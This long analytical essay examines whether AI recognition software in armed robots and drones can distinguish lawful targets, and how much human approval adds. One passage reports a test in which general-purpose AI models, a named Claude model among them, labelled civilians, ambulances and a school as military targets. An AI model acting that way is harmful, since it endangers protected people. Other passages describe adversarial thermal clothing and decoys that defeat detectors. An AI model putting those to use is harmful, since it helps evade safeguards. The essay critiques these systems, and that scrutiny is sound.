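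Other researchers test whether the models know and respect military rules. In *ARMOR 2025*, Johns, Jin and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from the law of war, ROE and the Joint Ethics Regulation, the US military's code of official conduct, because existing safety tests ignore the rules that govern military operations. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) places models in a simulated military crisis and measures how well they avoid the worst violations. Both concern models that help people plan or decide. A good score would reassure a staff officer who asks a model about ROE, but it would not show that a robot can recognise when a rule applies.

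*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes turning rules of engagement, targeting directives, the commander's intent and each mission plan into clauses that software would execute after a legal officer had reviewed them. For some types of engagement, several officers would each have a separate "legal interlock", and the system could use force only if every interlock returned "allow". The paper illustrates mission plans with a fictional search-and-rescue drone and leaves lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper.

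It claims that the commander's judgement would apply to each engagement "at the speed of the system". If the officers had to look at each target and decide, the system would have to wait for them, and this would be per-shot endorsement by several officers. If the interlocks can keep up with the machine, they must be applying judgements that the officers made earlier, which is the same as pre-programmed rules of engagement. Separate interlocks would still be useful against hackers, because taking over one would not be enough to authorise force. They would be much less useful against wrong sensor data. If three officers' interlocks all depend on the same thermal camera and its data misidentifies a folded stretcher as a rifle, all three can return "allow".

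## Can a machine tell lawful targets from unlawful ones on the ground?

The error rate of recognition software depends on what it has to recognise. The easiest task is to recognise a type of object, such as a tank or a person. Telling friend from enemy is harder, because the two sides may look alike. The hardest task is to judge whether a person is a civilian or a fighter, and whether they are surrendering or wounded. Most published measurements cover only the recognition of object types.

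### Recognising a type of object

*Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested eight families of detection software on military footage that no public model could have been trained on. The test used 3,316 frames from 80 videos of people and vehicles, recorded by drones and ground cameras in France and Norway. Some of the footage was shot in rain or snow, and in some of it trees partly hid the people or vehicles.

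The researchers scored the software by average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 percent and is higher when a model finds more objects and raises fewer false alarms. A detection counted only if the area shared by the model's box and the true box was at least half of the total area the two covered. The best model scored 29.3 percent overall and 29.7 percent on footage from the ground.

Models lost some marks because their boxes left out a tank's gun barrel, which would hardly matter to a gunner, so this result doesn't mean that the model missed seven objects in ten. The models were also trained on civilian images, and an army that trained them on its own footage should get better results. But the test was easier than a robot's job in one way, because the researchers merged civilian and military vehicles into one class. A model could have got a perfect score without being able to tell a bus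 from a T-72 tank.

Small objects, those covering less than 32 × 32 pixels, were by far the hardest. On a stricter version of the score, the best result was about 59 percent for large objects but only 8 percent for small ones.

People on a forest track appear small in a thermal image. If the camera spreads 640 pixels across a 20-degree view, a person 1.8 m tall is about 8 pixels high at 400 m and 22 pixels high at 150 m. At 150 m, a rifle or spade handle 5 cm thick is about 0.6 of a pixel wide. A lens with a 5-degree view would make everything four times larger but show only a quarter of the scene's width.

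Thermal images also lose detail that daylight cameras keep. *Universal computational thermal imaging overcoming the ghosting effect* (2026) shows field scenes that are blurry and almost indistinguishable in ordinary thermal images, both day and night. Its new processing method recovers much of the missing texture. This could help a machine recognize shapes, but a sharper image of a man with a rifle still doesn't show which side he is on.

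Background objects also cause false alarms. *Traditional and Recent Approaches for Infrared Small Target Detection* (2026), a review, lists vegetation and the varied shapes of buildings among the things that interfere with detection. *Text-IRSTD* (2025) compares six infrared detectors trained on one set of images and tested on another. They found between 76 and 87 percent of the small targets, but wrongly marked between 30 and 141 pixels per million, or roughly 10 to 46 pixels in a 640 × 512 image. Software can discard many of these by ignoring marks that last only a frame or two, but this does not filter out stationary objects such as warm rocks, which stay visible for longer.

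Combat data from Ukraine mostly concern range. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* cites a CSIS finding that the range of automatic recognition there has increased from 300 m to an average of 1 km, and to 2 km in ideal conditions. The models can identify tanks, artillery, vehicles and infantry. These figures don't measure how often the software is right, and they mainly describe drones, which look down on their targets. ZIR, a Ukrainian recognition module, was trained on publicly available data. Publicly available models performed poorly in the European test, which is a good reason to ask for ZIR's error rates before anyone connects it to a gun.

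### What happened to Maven's 60 percent

People often quote a comparison between soldiers and Project Maven, a Pentagon programme begun in 2017 to bring AI into military work. According to 2024 Bloomberg figures relayed by Nordot, soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 percent of the time and Maven about 60 percent. In snow, Maven's figure fell to 30 percent.

These figures are weak evidence of how well a ground robot would identify targets. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes one of the Army's exercises with the system, in which software scanned satellite images and picked out a decommissioned tank for soldiers to confirm. A satellite sees the whole top of a vehicle, whereas a robot may see only part of one side through branches. The percentages also leave out false alarms, so we can't tell from them how far to trust a detection.

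A week into Maven's first combat trials, its software identified people, vehicles and types of building in drone video with about 80 percent accuracy, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*. That is higher than the later figure, but the images and the task were different, so the drop does not show that Maven got worse.

Maven has changed since 2024, when Brigadier General John Cogbill, deputy commander of the corps that tested it, gave the system a "C", as AFCEA reported. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes dramatic improvement, but its evidence concerns speed and staffing. CSIS reports that the system helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, and that in exercises in 2023 and 2024 about 20 people matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in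 the Iraq war. It gives no new recognition rate, and human analysts still review the software's labels.

Maven's 60 percent is therefore a poor guide to current software, but faster targeting doesn't prove the software now makes few mistakes. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about the project, told NPR (2026) she had heard claims that the military could control such errors rather well. She thinks this needs continual testing.

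### Telling friend from enemy

None of these tests measured whether software could tell one side's soldiers or vehicles from the other's. That is a serious gap for Ukraine, where both armies use some of the same tanks and where recognition software has already mistaken a Ukrainian soldier for a Russian.

People have trouble with this too. Ukrainian soldiers sometimes shoot down their own drones because they can't tell in time whose they are, according to Topky.sk's *Šokujúce priznanie ukrajinských vojakov*. Mykyta Rozhkov of Frontline Robotics said it may be safer to shoot at something that looks like a drone less than 100 m away. Nobody knows how many drones Ukraine has lost this way. A soldier under a drone has a few seconds to decide, whereas the operator on the forest track has minutes, so human judgement would probably be better at a robot's controls than these cases suggest.

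The best evidence of which side someone is on often comes from outside the camera image. Drone crews message neighbouring units before they fly, and Ukraine's Delta system combines information from drones, satellites and other sensors on a shared battlefield map. A robot with a working link could check such a map before firing. Without a link, it would have only the last positions it received, which would be wrong for a patrol that had got lost.

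An army could also give its soldiers radio tags that signal the robot not to fire. This would protect soldiers whose tags work, but a person without a tag is not necessarily an enemy, because civilians don't carry tags either. A robot that treated everyone without a tag as hostile might rarely shoot its own side and still kill many civilians.

### Judging status and conduct

*HMD Vision-based Teleoperating UGV and UAV for Hostile Environment using Deep Learning* (2016) described a remotely operated robot whose software labelled a person with a gun a "probable terrorist" and a person without one a civilian. Because the label depends only on whether the person has a gun, the software would label a farmer with a shotgun a probable terrorist and an enemy machine-gunner eating lunch away from his gun a civilian, however well it detected guns.

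A more recent case shows that a weapon may correctly recognise an object that it should not attack. On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone struck a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. ČT24's *Ruský dron řízený AI zabil tři civilisty*, which relays The New York Times, reports that the drone was heading for fuel tanks but hit a nearby structure. Investigators found no radio on board and worked out from the drone's unencrypted computer that its developers had trained it to recognise civilian objects, including fuel tanks. This is stronger evidence of a self-targeting weapon than the claims about the V2U, although it still comes from Ukrainian investigators.

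International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* explains that human operators had sent the drone to the area, where it picked its own target. Developers claim that such systems can be more precise than a remote pilot, but precision would not have helped here unless the software could also recognise the people standing beside the tanks and treat their presence as a reason not to attack.

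Protective symbols are the easiest sign of status for software to find. In *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (2021), a standard detector found the markings on tents and trucks in pictures of a mobile military hospital. The paper describes other recognition problems, including basic signs of surrender and people who are *hors de combat*, as ranging "from easy to difficult, but not impossible". But finding large symbols at one hospital doesn't show how often software would miss a dirty armband on a medic at night.

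*A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (2023) notes that most people whom the law protects wear no symbol, and proposes that weapons recognise them from their condition and situation, for instance from injuries in drone video. That would put the burden of identification on the attacker instead of the wounded person, which seems right. But it would also require software to interpret condition and situation, which cameras show least clearly.

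In November 2026, the AI evaluation company Vals published a test of whether general-purpose models could find military targets in drone images. Vals ran nearly 400 simulations with images, mostly synthetic, that contained civilians and civilian infrastructure. Models from several companies regularly identified civilians, ambulances and surrendering soldiers as military targets, according to Bloomberg's account in NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests*.

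In another experiment, the models examined real satellite images of part of southern Iran, including a school in Minab where a strike had killed more than 100 children earlier in the year. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 selected the school as a military objective in 22 of 32 trials. OpenAI's models did not select it in the same test, but three of them chose it between 9 and 13 times when the researchers changed only the wording of the request.

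The test shows that a model with broad general knowledge doesn't automatically recognise protected people. The results do not give an error rate for weapons, because the researchers tested commercial models rather than recognition software for a robot, and left out the legal checks and human review that armies use. They also could not test the special versions that the Pentagon has. Anthropic itself said that today's most advanced AI systems are not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons.

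### Why surrender is so hard to detect

Software that estimates the positions of a person's arms can detect raised hands in a clear picture. But people also surrender by dropping a rifle, waving a cloth, holding up a sign or lying face down. A man who is surrendering may raise only one hand because the other is broken. And people may raise both hands without surrendering, for example to climb over a trunk or signal to those behind them.

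Wounds are even harder to detect. On a thermal image, a figure lying still beside a track could be unconscious, asleep or aiming a rifle. Blood might show up as a warm patch for a while, but so might ground where somebody has just been lying. A human operator could also misread this image, but can consider what happened before it, such as an explosion ten seconds earlier, or send a drone for a closer look.

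An agreed signal would make surrender easier to recognise, and *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* includes beacons among the possible signs. The software would still have to judge from posture whether a soldier is surrendering if he has no beacon or has never heard of the signal. If the robot always holds fire when it detects the signal, some attackers will fake it to get close.

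Russian soldiers in Ukraine have surrendered to robots, but people controlled those robots, so the surrenders are not evidence that software can recognise surrender. According to The Decoder, CSIS found that nobody in Ukraine had fielded a system that finds, selects and attacks targets entirely by itself.

### Why the place matters as much as the classifier

Where few people are lawful targets, most of the people that even good recognition software flags can be unlawful targets. Suppose 1,000 people pass a robot, 10 of them lawful targets, and it flags 90 percent of the lawful targets and 2 percent of everyone else. It would flag 9 lawful targets and about 20 other people.

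| | Village road with 20 targets | Front-line position with 800 targets |
|---|---|---|
| Targets flagged | 18 | 720 |
| Targets missed | 2 | 80 |
| Others flagged by mistake | about 20 | 4 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | about 52% | about 0.6% |

The software is the same in both places. A flag multiplies the odds that a person is a target by 90 ÷ 2 = 45. On the road, the odds start at 20 to 980, or 1 to 49, and a flag raises them to 45 to 49, slightly worse than even. At the front-line position, they start at 4 to 1 and rise to 180 to 1.

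The false-alarm rate would have to fall roughly a hundredfold, from 2 percent to about 1 in 5,400, for 99 percent of the robot's flags on the road to be right. A commander could get the same reliability immediately by moving the robot to the front-line position. Where the robot is used therefore matters as much as how well its classifier works, and a manufacturer can't honestly quote a single figure for how often its robot's detections are correct.

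A second check helps if it makes different mistakes. If the robot flagged only people picked out by both its first sensor and an equally accurate second one with independent errors, about 98 percent of its flags on the road would be right. It would also miss more targets, finding only 16 of the 20. Running the same software again on the next frame is not an independent check, because a folded stretcher that looks like a rifle in one frame will probably look like one in the next.

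Some users may already rely on choosing the right location instead of on the machine recognising lawful targets. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* reports an account by Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone engineer, of an attack near Bakhmut about two years earlier, in which ten drones flew towards Russian positions without any connection to their operators. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said. In his account, which is the only evidence for the attack, operators who later flew over the area found that the drones had hit a couple of soldiers and a truck. If his account is true, the drones hardly needed to tell soldiers from civilians, because whoever chose the area had assumed there were no civilians in it.

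Such an assumption can become false within hours. Villagers may come back for their belongings, or friendly troops may capture the position. The robot's software would work as well as before, but many more of its detections would be wrong.

A high share of enemy soldiers also doesn't prevent errors about people who are surrendering or wounded. Suppose 40 of the 800 people counted as targets at the front-line position are surrendering or wounded, and the software can't recognise this. It will flag about 36 of them. Together with the 4 other mistakes, that makes 40 wrong flags out of 724, or 5.5 percent, about ten times the share in the table. Soldiers are also most likely to be wounded or surrender in places where almost everyone is an enemy soldier.

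### Disguises and decoys

The arithmetic so far leaves out attempts to deceive the robot. In his book *Four Battlegrounds*, Paul Scharre describes a test in which US Marines tried to do this. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, had spent six days training a detector with them. Eight Marines then tried to reach the robot and touch it without being detected, according to Business Insider. Two somersaulted for 300 m, two hid under a cardboard box, and another walked behind fir branches.

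*Marines Outwitted an AI Security Camera by Hiding in a Cardboard Box* (Hauptman, 2023) explains that the trick worked because the system was meant to detect humans and the Marines did not look human. A human guard might have missed someone crawling carefully through grass, but would surely have noticed a box with people giggling inside.

Developers have had time to add somersaults and boxes to their training images, and Ukrainian recognition models are supposed to spot decoys and camouflage that fool people. But methods of deception have improved too. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026) reports tests of clothing designed to hide its wearer from thermal detection software. The clothing defeated the detector in 78 percent of images taken in sunshine, 76 percent under cloud and 75 percent in fog, with 1,200 images for each condition. It also worked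 on city roads, hillsides and riversides.

These are rates for single images. A robot that watches someone for a minute gets hundreds of chances to detect them, and a few clear detections may be enough. But an attacker in such clothing could also crouch behind a bush, making detection harder.

A disguise of this kind makes a robot miss an enemy, which endangers the soldiers it protects but not the villagers. The obvious remedy, making the robot treat every warm moving object as a possible person and every possible person as a possible attacker, would endanger the villagers by raising the false-alarm rate. Doubling that rate from 2 to 4 percent on the village road would produce about 39 mistaken flags for the same 18 correct ones.

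Decoys make the robot detect a target that isn't there. A robot that fires at a heated plywood tank may only waste ammunition and reveal its position. The consequences are worse if the enemy puts the decoy near a house, or if repeated decoys lead the robot's owners to raise or lower its threshold to the enemy's advantage.

### One mistake in every robot

Recognition software also fails when no enemy is trying to deceive it. Shuvo, Panth and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Military Detection Using Drone Imagery Across Multiple Visual Spectrums*, note that an existing collection of military drone images doesn't cover the range of conditions in real operations. They also worked on thermal and night images, but no collection can include every combination of weather, clothing, damage and background. For example, someone carrying a door out of a ruined house may be an ordinary sight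 in a war but appear in none of the training images.

The resulting errors are not spread evenly. Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, present a method that groups a classifier's mistakes and describes each group in terms people can understand. The method could reveal, for example, that a model fails mostly on vehicles in snow. They point out that military images are difficult to group because the models that do the grouping were trained on few of them, and because the surroundings vary less than in images from other fields.

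Systematic errors matter more when many robots run the same software. Suppose each of 100 sentries has a 2 percent chance of mistaking a certain kind of folded stretcher for a rifle. If stretcher parties pass all of them, about two sentries will make the mistake. If 100 robots share a model that always makes this mistake, all 100 will misidentify the stretcher, even if the model's average error rate over a year is the same as the sentries'. An enemy who finds a disguise that works could also use it against every robot until the army changes the software.

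A shared model also has an advantage, because engineers can correct an error in every robot overnight, which no army can do with its soldiers. But they have to learn of the error first. If the robot was out of contact and nobody examined the bodies, the army may record the stretcher party as three enemy dead and leave the software unchanged.

### Are soldiers any better?

Supporters of autonomous weapons point out that soldiers make terrible mistakes too. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022) cites an analysis by CNA of more than 2,000 incidents in which military operations harmed civilians. CNA sorted them into twelve pathways, each a form of either misidentification or collateral damage.

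The analysis doesn't give a human error rate, because CNA counted only the occasions when something went wrong. Nobody recorded how often soldiers correctly held fire, for example when they saw a farmer carrying a spade. Even the 84 percent for soldiers in the Maven comparison covers only tanks in images and leaves out how often they saw a tank where there wasn't one.

*Bad, mad, and cooked* uses the incidents to argue for software that warns people. It could detect civilians who have just entered an area, or differences between a recent image and the earlier estimate of who was there. It might also help when a vehicle full of civilians has replaced the one soldiers were following. Such software is much easier to justify than autonomous fire. A robot that recognised only 60 percent of civilians as civilians would be a disaster, but a warning system that found only 60 percent of the civilians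 soldiers had overlooked could still save many lives, as long as soldiers didn't treat the absence of a warning as proof that no civilians were there.

A fair test would compare the robot with the person who would otherwise decide whether to fire. For a ground robot, that is usually an operator at a screen rather than a frightened rifleman who may be shot if he waits. Both should see the same scenes through the same camera and have the same time to decide. The scenes should include a realistic share of villagers, friendly soldiers, wounded people and people surrendering in different ways, as well as snow, smoke and deliberate disguises. The testers should count mistaken shots and missed attackers separately, because a single accuracy figure could hide the fact that a robot which never misses an attacker also shoots every villager. Somebody other than the manufacturer should choose the scenes.

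The test would also have to be large. If a robot makes no mistakes in *n* independent encounters with people it must not shoot, its true error rate is below about 3 ÷ *n* with 95 percent confidence. Showing that it meets the village road's requirement of 1 false alarm in 5,400 would take about 16,000 such encounters without an error. The European footage contains 5,414 marked images of people, but many show the same person a moment later, so they amount to far fewer independent encounters. Each new version of the software would need at least part of the test again, because fixing errors with stretchers could introduce errors with spades.

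## Does an endorsing person add judgement?

On the village road, the software flagged 18 lawful targets and about 20 other people. If the robot needs endorsement, an operator sees all of these roughly 38 nominations and must approve each one before the robot fires. This lowers the share of shots that are mistakes only if the operator rejects a larger share of the wrong nominations than of the right ones. An operator who decided by tossing a coin would stop about half the mistaken shots and half the justified ones, so about 53 percent of the remaining shots would still be mistakes.

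Suppose a careful reviewer rejects 90 percent of wrong nominations and 10 percent of right ones, while a trusting reviewer rejects 30 percent of wrong nominations and 2 percent of right ones. These figures are invented.

| | Right shots | Wrong shots | Share of shots that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | 18 | 20 | 53% |
| Coin toss | 9 | 10 | 53% |
| Trusting reviewer | about 18 | 14 | 44% |
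| Careful reviewer | about 16 | 2 | 11% |

The careful reviewer's approval multiplies by nine the odds that a nomination is right (90 ÷ 10). The trusting reviewer's approval multiplies them by only 1.4 (98 ÷ 70), and an army might get the same improvement without a reviewer by raising the software's threshold.

Both reviewers satisfy a rule that a human must approve every shot. Counting rejections doesn't show whether a reviewer is good either, because the careful reviewer rejects about 20 of the 38 nominations and the coin rejects 19. Measuring a reviewer's judgement requires knowing which nominations were right.

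### Consent to a faulty plan

Psychologists who study automation call endorsement "management by consent" and a veto window "management by exception". Ruff and colleagues compared the two in 2002, in a simulation where operators used several remote vehicles to find targets. Management by consent gave better results than management by exception or fully manual control. This favours endorsement over a veto window, but good overall performance doesn't show that operators caught the machine's mistakes.

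*Management by consent in human-machine systems* (Olson and Sarter, 2001) reports an experiment in which 30 Boeing 757 pilots flew eight simulated descents and responded to instructions from air traffic control. Each descent contained a conflict. Sometimes the instruction contained incompatible goals, and sometimes the aircraft's automation carried it out inappropriately. The pilots often failed to notice the conflict, especially under time pressure, and so did not stop the automation. They were worst at noticing when the automation was carrying out an instruction wrongly.

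The pilots were trained and knew their equipment, so inexperience is a poor explanation for their failures. An operator of an armed robot could make the same kind of mistake, checking carefully that the leading figure has a rifle but not noticing that the software has chosen a burst that will also hit the two people behind him.

### Experiments on whom to shoot

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, asked participants to judge from uncertain images whether they were seeing enemy fighters or civilians, and then to decide whether to kill them. A robot sometimes disagreed with them at random, so its disagreement contained no information. In most of these cases, participants still changed both their identification and their decision, and their accuracy fell. It made no difference whether the robot was in the room or on a screen.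 Participants trusted a more humanlike robot only slightly more.

These participants were closer to the trusting reviewer than to the careful one. But Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, found much more resistance to bad advice among 236 cadets tested in 2025 at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. The cadets had up to ten seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. An adviser, described as either an AI or a human analyst, then gave an answer that was right or wrong at random, and the cadets could change theirs.

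The comparison group came from an earlier run of the experiment in nine countries, which Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn describe in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). Of the 9,000 adults in that sample, those who knew a little about AI were prone to rely on it too much, while those who knew more tended to judge it more accurately. For the comparison with West Point, the researchers selected the 702 people who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

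Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of the easier trials, and civilians did so in 9.0 percent. These percentages understate the problem because they include trials in which the advice was right. After adjusting for age, sex and several other differences, Kahn and colleagues estimate that cadets switched in 8.3 percent of trials with wrong advice and civilians in 18.2 percent.

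They also report that both groups rejected right advice in about 45 percent of the easier trials, but this figure is doubtful. The 236 cadets each did five easier trials, and 44 percent of all tasks came with AI advice, which would make about 519 easier trials with advice. The study counts 516, so it seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet. A cadet who was right from the start and kept the same answer would then count as having rejected the advice. The comparison between cadets and civilians is still useful, but the study doesn't provide the two rejection rates needed for the table.

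It's also unclear why the cadets did better. They had military training and knew more about AI, but they were also better at the task, getting 77 percent right in practice rounds while the civilians got 52 percent, barely better than guessing. The gap in switching remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but they don't claim to have shown that training caused it. The civilians also took the test in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot.

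The two studies differ so much partly because the cadets could check the advice. In the easier trials, the picture showed enough of the aircraft to determine the answer, and the cadets had a guide to compare it with. Holbrook's participants had to decide under uncertainty. An operator who sees three pale shapes at 400 m is in much the same position, because the image doesn't show enough to determine whether the software is right. At 150 m, with a better lens, the operator may be closer to the cadets' position.

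Participants in both experiments also gave their own answer before they received any advice, which made their task easier in one way than reviewing nominations. An operator reviewing a robot's nomination sees the figure with a box already around it and has no earlier answer to defend, which probably makes it easier to agree.

The West Point study also measured only one of the two forms of automation bias, acting on wrong advice. The other form is failing to act because the machine gave no alert. An operator who watches for boxes might not notice an infiltrator the software missed, even one plainly visible on the screen.

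People's own accounts of how they treat a machine's advice are more reassuring. In *Robots in the moral loop*, participants considered ethical decisions in a military setting with advice from either a robot or a human. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer", and none of those with the robot described following it blindly. But USAARL, the US Army's aeromedical research laboratory, reports that Army aviators' stated trust in automation did not predict how much they used it. Aviators were also more likely to comply with automation when their mental workload was higher. Asking operators whether they trust a robot too much may therefore reveal little about what they'll do in combat.

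Better software might also make reviewers less watchful. A review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more errors of this kind when automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. Suppose an improvement cuts the wrong nominations on the village road from 20 to 5. The careful reviewer would have let through 2 of the original 20 and, by staying careful, would let through an average of 0.5 of the 5. If the improvement made that reviewer trusting, an average of 3.5 wrong shots would get through.

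People can also trust a machine too little. In 1988, the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after disregarding correct information from the ship's Aegis combat system. A reviewer who had learned to distrust every box would not prevent such a mistake.

### The Patriot shootdowns

Patriot is an American air defence system that launches missiles at aircraft and ballistic missiles. In its semi-automatic mode it needs a person's authorisation to fire, and in its automatic mode it fires unless a person stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot units fired at 11 targets, of which nine were Iraqi ballistic missiles and two were friendly aircraft.

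The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the British Ministry of Defence's summary of the inquiry, reports that as the Tornado began to descend, Patriot's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at the battery. The battery sent a radio signal to check whether the aircraft was friendly, but received no reply. The Patriot crew fired in self-defence, killing both men in the Tornado.

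The crew had followed their rules of engagement. But the software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad, because its designers had based them on missiles from all over the world rather than those Iraq was likely to have. The Tornado's identification equipment also had a fault, probably in its power supply, that the aircrew didn't know about. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted identification signal that all coalition aircraft used.

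The Patriot crew had little independent evidence with which to question the classification. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach their headquarters only through a radio relay at another battery. The inquiry thought that a wider picture of the airspace would probably have helped them recognise the Tornado as friendly.

Their training also taught them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and it paid little attention to false alarms. The British Ministry of Defence says they had about a minute to decide, and that the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado if they had waited, because its flight path was changing. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, says they had less than ten seconds. A more sceptical crew could probably have saved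 the Tornado with a minute to decide, but less than ten seconds would have left them very little time to question the system.

After this, Patriot units tried to add a second check before firing. Hawley explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that they kept the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. Then radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The officer in charge at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, and either didn't know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first launcher to become ready fired an interceptor. Its seeker found a US Navy F/A-18 instead, and the pilot died.

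The second look failed because the officer took "ready" as preparation for the decision to fire, while the system treated it as the last condition before launch. A robot with an arming switch could have the same flaw if the operator arms the gun only to be prepared and the software treats that as approval to fire.

It is less clear how much the Tornado case can teach us about endorsement. In the British account, the crew decided to fire and launched the missile. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, describes American units' operation of Patriot in Iraq as "largely automatic", which sounds closer to giving the crew a veto. The F/A-18 case was clearly a failure of automatic mode with a human safeguard. Both cases still show that people who are supposed to check a machine may have neither the information nor the habits to do so.

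The high proportion of friendly aircraft made this worse, as the high proportion of villagers does on the village road. The Defense Science Board counted nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles and some 41,000 coalition flights, or more than 4,000 flights per engagement. Designers had built the automatic mode for heavy missile attacks, in which almost everything coming towards the battery would be hostile.

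The Army had reason to expect these errors, because earlier tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it tracked, but operators' training did not cover this. Developers assumed that operators would make up for the software's mistakes, and according to Hawley, nobody tested whether they could. Anyone who defends an armed robot on the grounds that it has an operator makes the same assumption, unless they have measured how often operators reject targets it has wrongly nominated.

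### Lavender and the 20-second check

Lavender is Israeli software that uses intelligence data to mark people in Gaza as suspected members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It has no weapon of its own, but it is relevant here because of how officers reportedly reviewed the names it produced.

In April 2024, the Israeli magazine +972 reported that the army had used a system called Lavender to mark tens of thousands of people for assassination with little human oversight (Abraham, 2024). The magazine also shared its sources' accounts with the Guardian (Fortune, 2024). According to an excerpt in Longreads (2024), the army gave officers sweeping approval early in the war to adopt Lavender's lists, without requiring them to check thoroughly why the software had chosen someone or to examine the raw data. One source said that people often acted only as a "rubber stamp" and spent about 20 seconds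 on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to make sure the person was male. Another source, identified as B. in Common Dreams, also described checking for "just a few seconds".

The Israeli army disputes this account of the human role. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024), the army confirmed that its intelligence officers use AI but says the output is only advisory and humans make the key decisions. This doesn't fully contradict the sources, since an officer who approves a name after 20 seconds has still formally made the decision. The dispute is mostly over how much thought the officer gave it first.

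Kahn and colleagues think the reports that officers made decisions in seconds were probably wrong. They cite a later Washington Post investigation and attribute the army's use of Lavender to the level of confidence that commanders had agreed to accept under Israel's rules of engagement. If so, the most important decision came before any officer looked at a name. An attentive officer who followed the rules would approve a man as a target if the evidence against him met a low threshold, and a longer review would not change that unless the rules changed.

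If the anonymous sources are right, the problem was also that the officers checked only whether the target was male. +972 reported that Lavender was wrong about 10 percent of the time, which would mean about 100 mistakes in 1,000 names. If five of those 100 people were women, the check would catch those five and miss the other 95. Spending two minutes on the same check would not catch many more.

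The Patriot crew had to decide quickly because they thought a missile was coming at them. A man at home usually poses no such immediate threat, so an army could take hours to check whether he is a fighter. If officers spent only seconds on this, it was probably because of the number of names and the pace their commanders wanted. +972 also reported on a system called Where's Daddy?, which The Conversation says alerted the military when marked people returned home. The alert may have created some urgency, but it didn't prevent officers from checking a man's name before he came home.

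### Making approval worth more

Independent evidence is the most promising remedy, because it gives the operator a reason to disagree that doesn't come from the software. On the forest track, the operator asked the neighbouring unit whether it had a patrol out. The answer didn't depend on the thermal camera or the recognition software, so it could have exposed a mistake in either. A second operator who looks at the same image with the same box adds much less. If two trusting reviewers made their mistakes independently, about 10 of the 20 wrong nominations on the village road would get past both, compared with 14 if the second always agreed with the first.

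The US Army tried to give Patriot crews better information by adding a coordination centre to the battalion command post. Hawley writes that shootings of friendly aircraft and the conditions that lead to them were still "all-too-frequent" in a 2006 test that included the centre. The soldiers in the test had also received inadequate training, so the result does not clearly show whether the centre helps.

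Another remedy is to have the operator judge the scene before the software shows its nomination. The West Point and Holbrook experiments both used this order, but neither compared it with showing the advice first, so they don't show how much it helps. Judging first would also lose some of the speed that armies want from nominations. The software could require a first judgement only when there is time, for example when the figures are still 400 m away and unaware of the robot.

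Showing the operator the software's reasons may help, but it can also backfire. According to CSET's *Trusted Partners*, defence research has focused less on studying trust between people and machines directly than on features such as transparency and explanations. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that designs work best when they make people engage critically with the output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too hard to follow can increase misplaced trust. If the robot highlights the long object and labels it "rifle", the operator learns what the software reacted to, but still doesn't know whether the object is a rifle or a folded stretcher. A prompt such as "can you see the stock and the barrel?" would at least make the operator look for those parts.

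An army could also tell operators how reliable the software is. In an experiment with a simulated friend-or-foe device on a rifle, participants matched their reliance to the device's reliability better when they were told how reliable it was. At West Point, cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of cases when the adviser had supposedly been tested extensively, compared with 4.6 percent when it was supposedly still in testing. Kahn and colleagues regard this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. But the advice in their experiment was right or wrong at random, so the "extensively tested" adviser was no better. The cadets believed the label, which is sensible only if the label is true. The label would also have to be true of the place where the software is used, since the same software's flags are wrong far more often on the village road than at the front-line position.

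Trainers would plant nominations that they know to be wrong, such as recorded video of a stretcher party, and count how many the operator rejects. A log of approvals cannot provide this count. Ten planted cases would usually be enough to tell the two invented reviewers apart. The careful one would reject at least six of the ten more than 99 percent of the time, and the trusting one would do so only about 5 percent of the time. Trainers would have to include correct nominations too, or an operator who rejected everything would get a perfect score.

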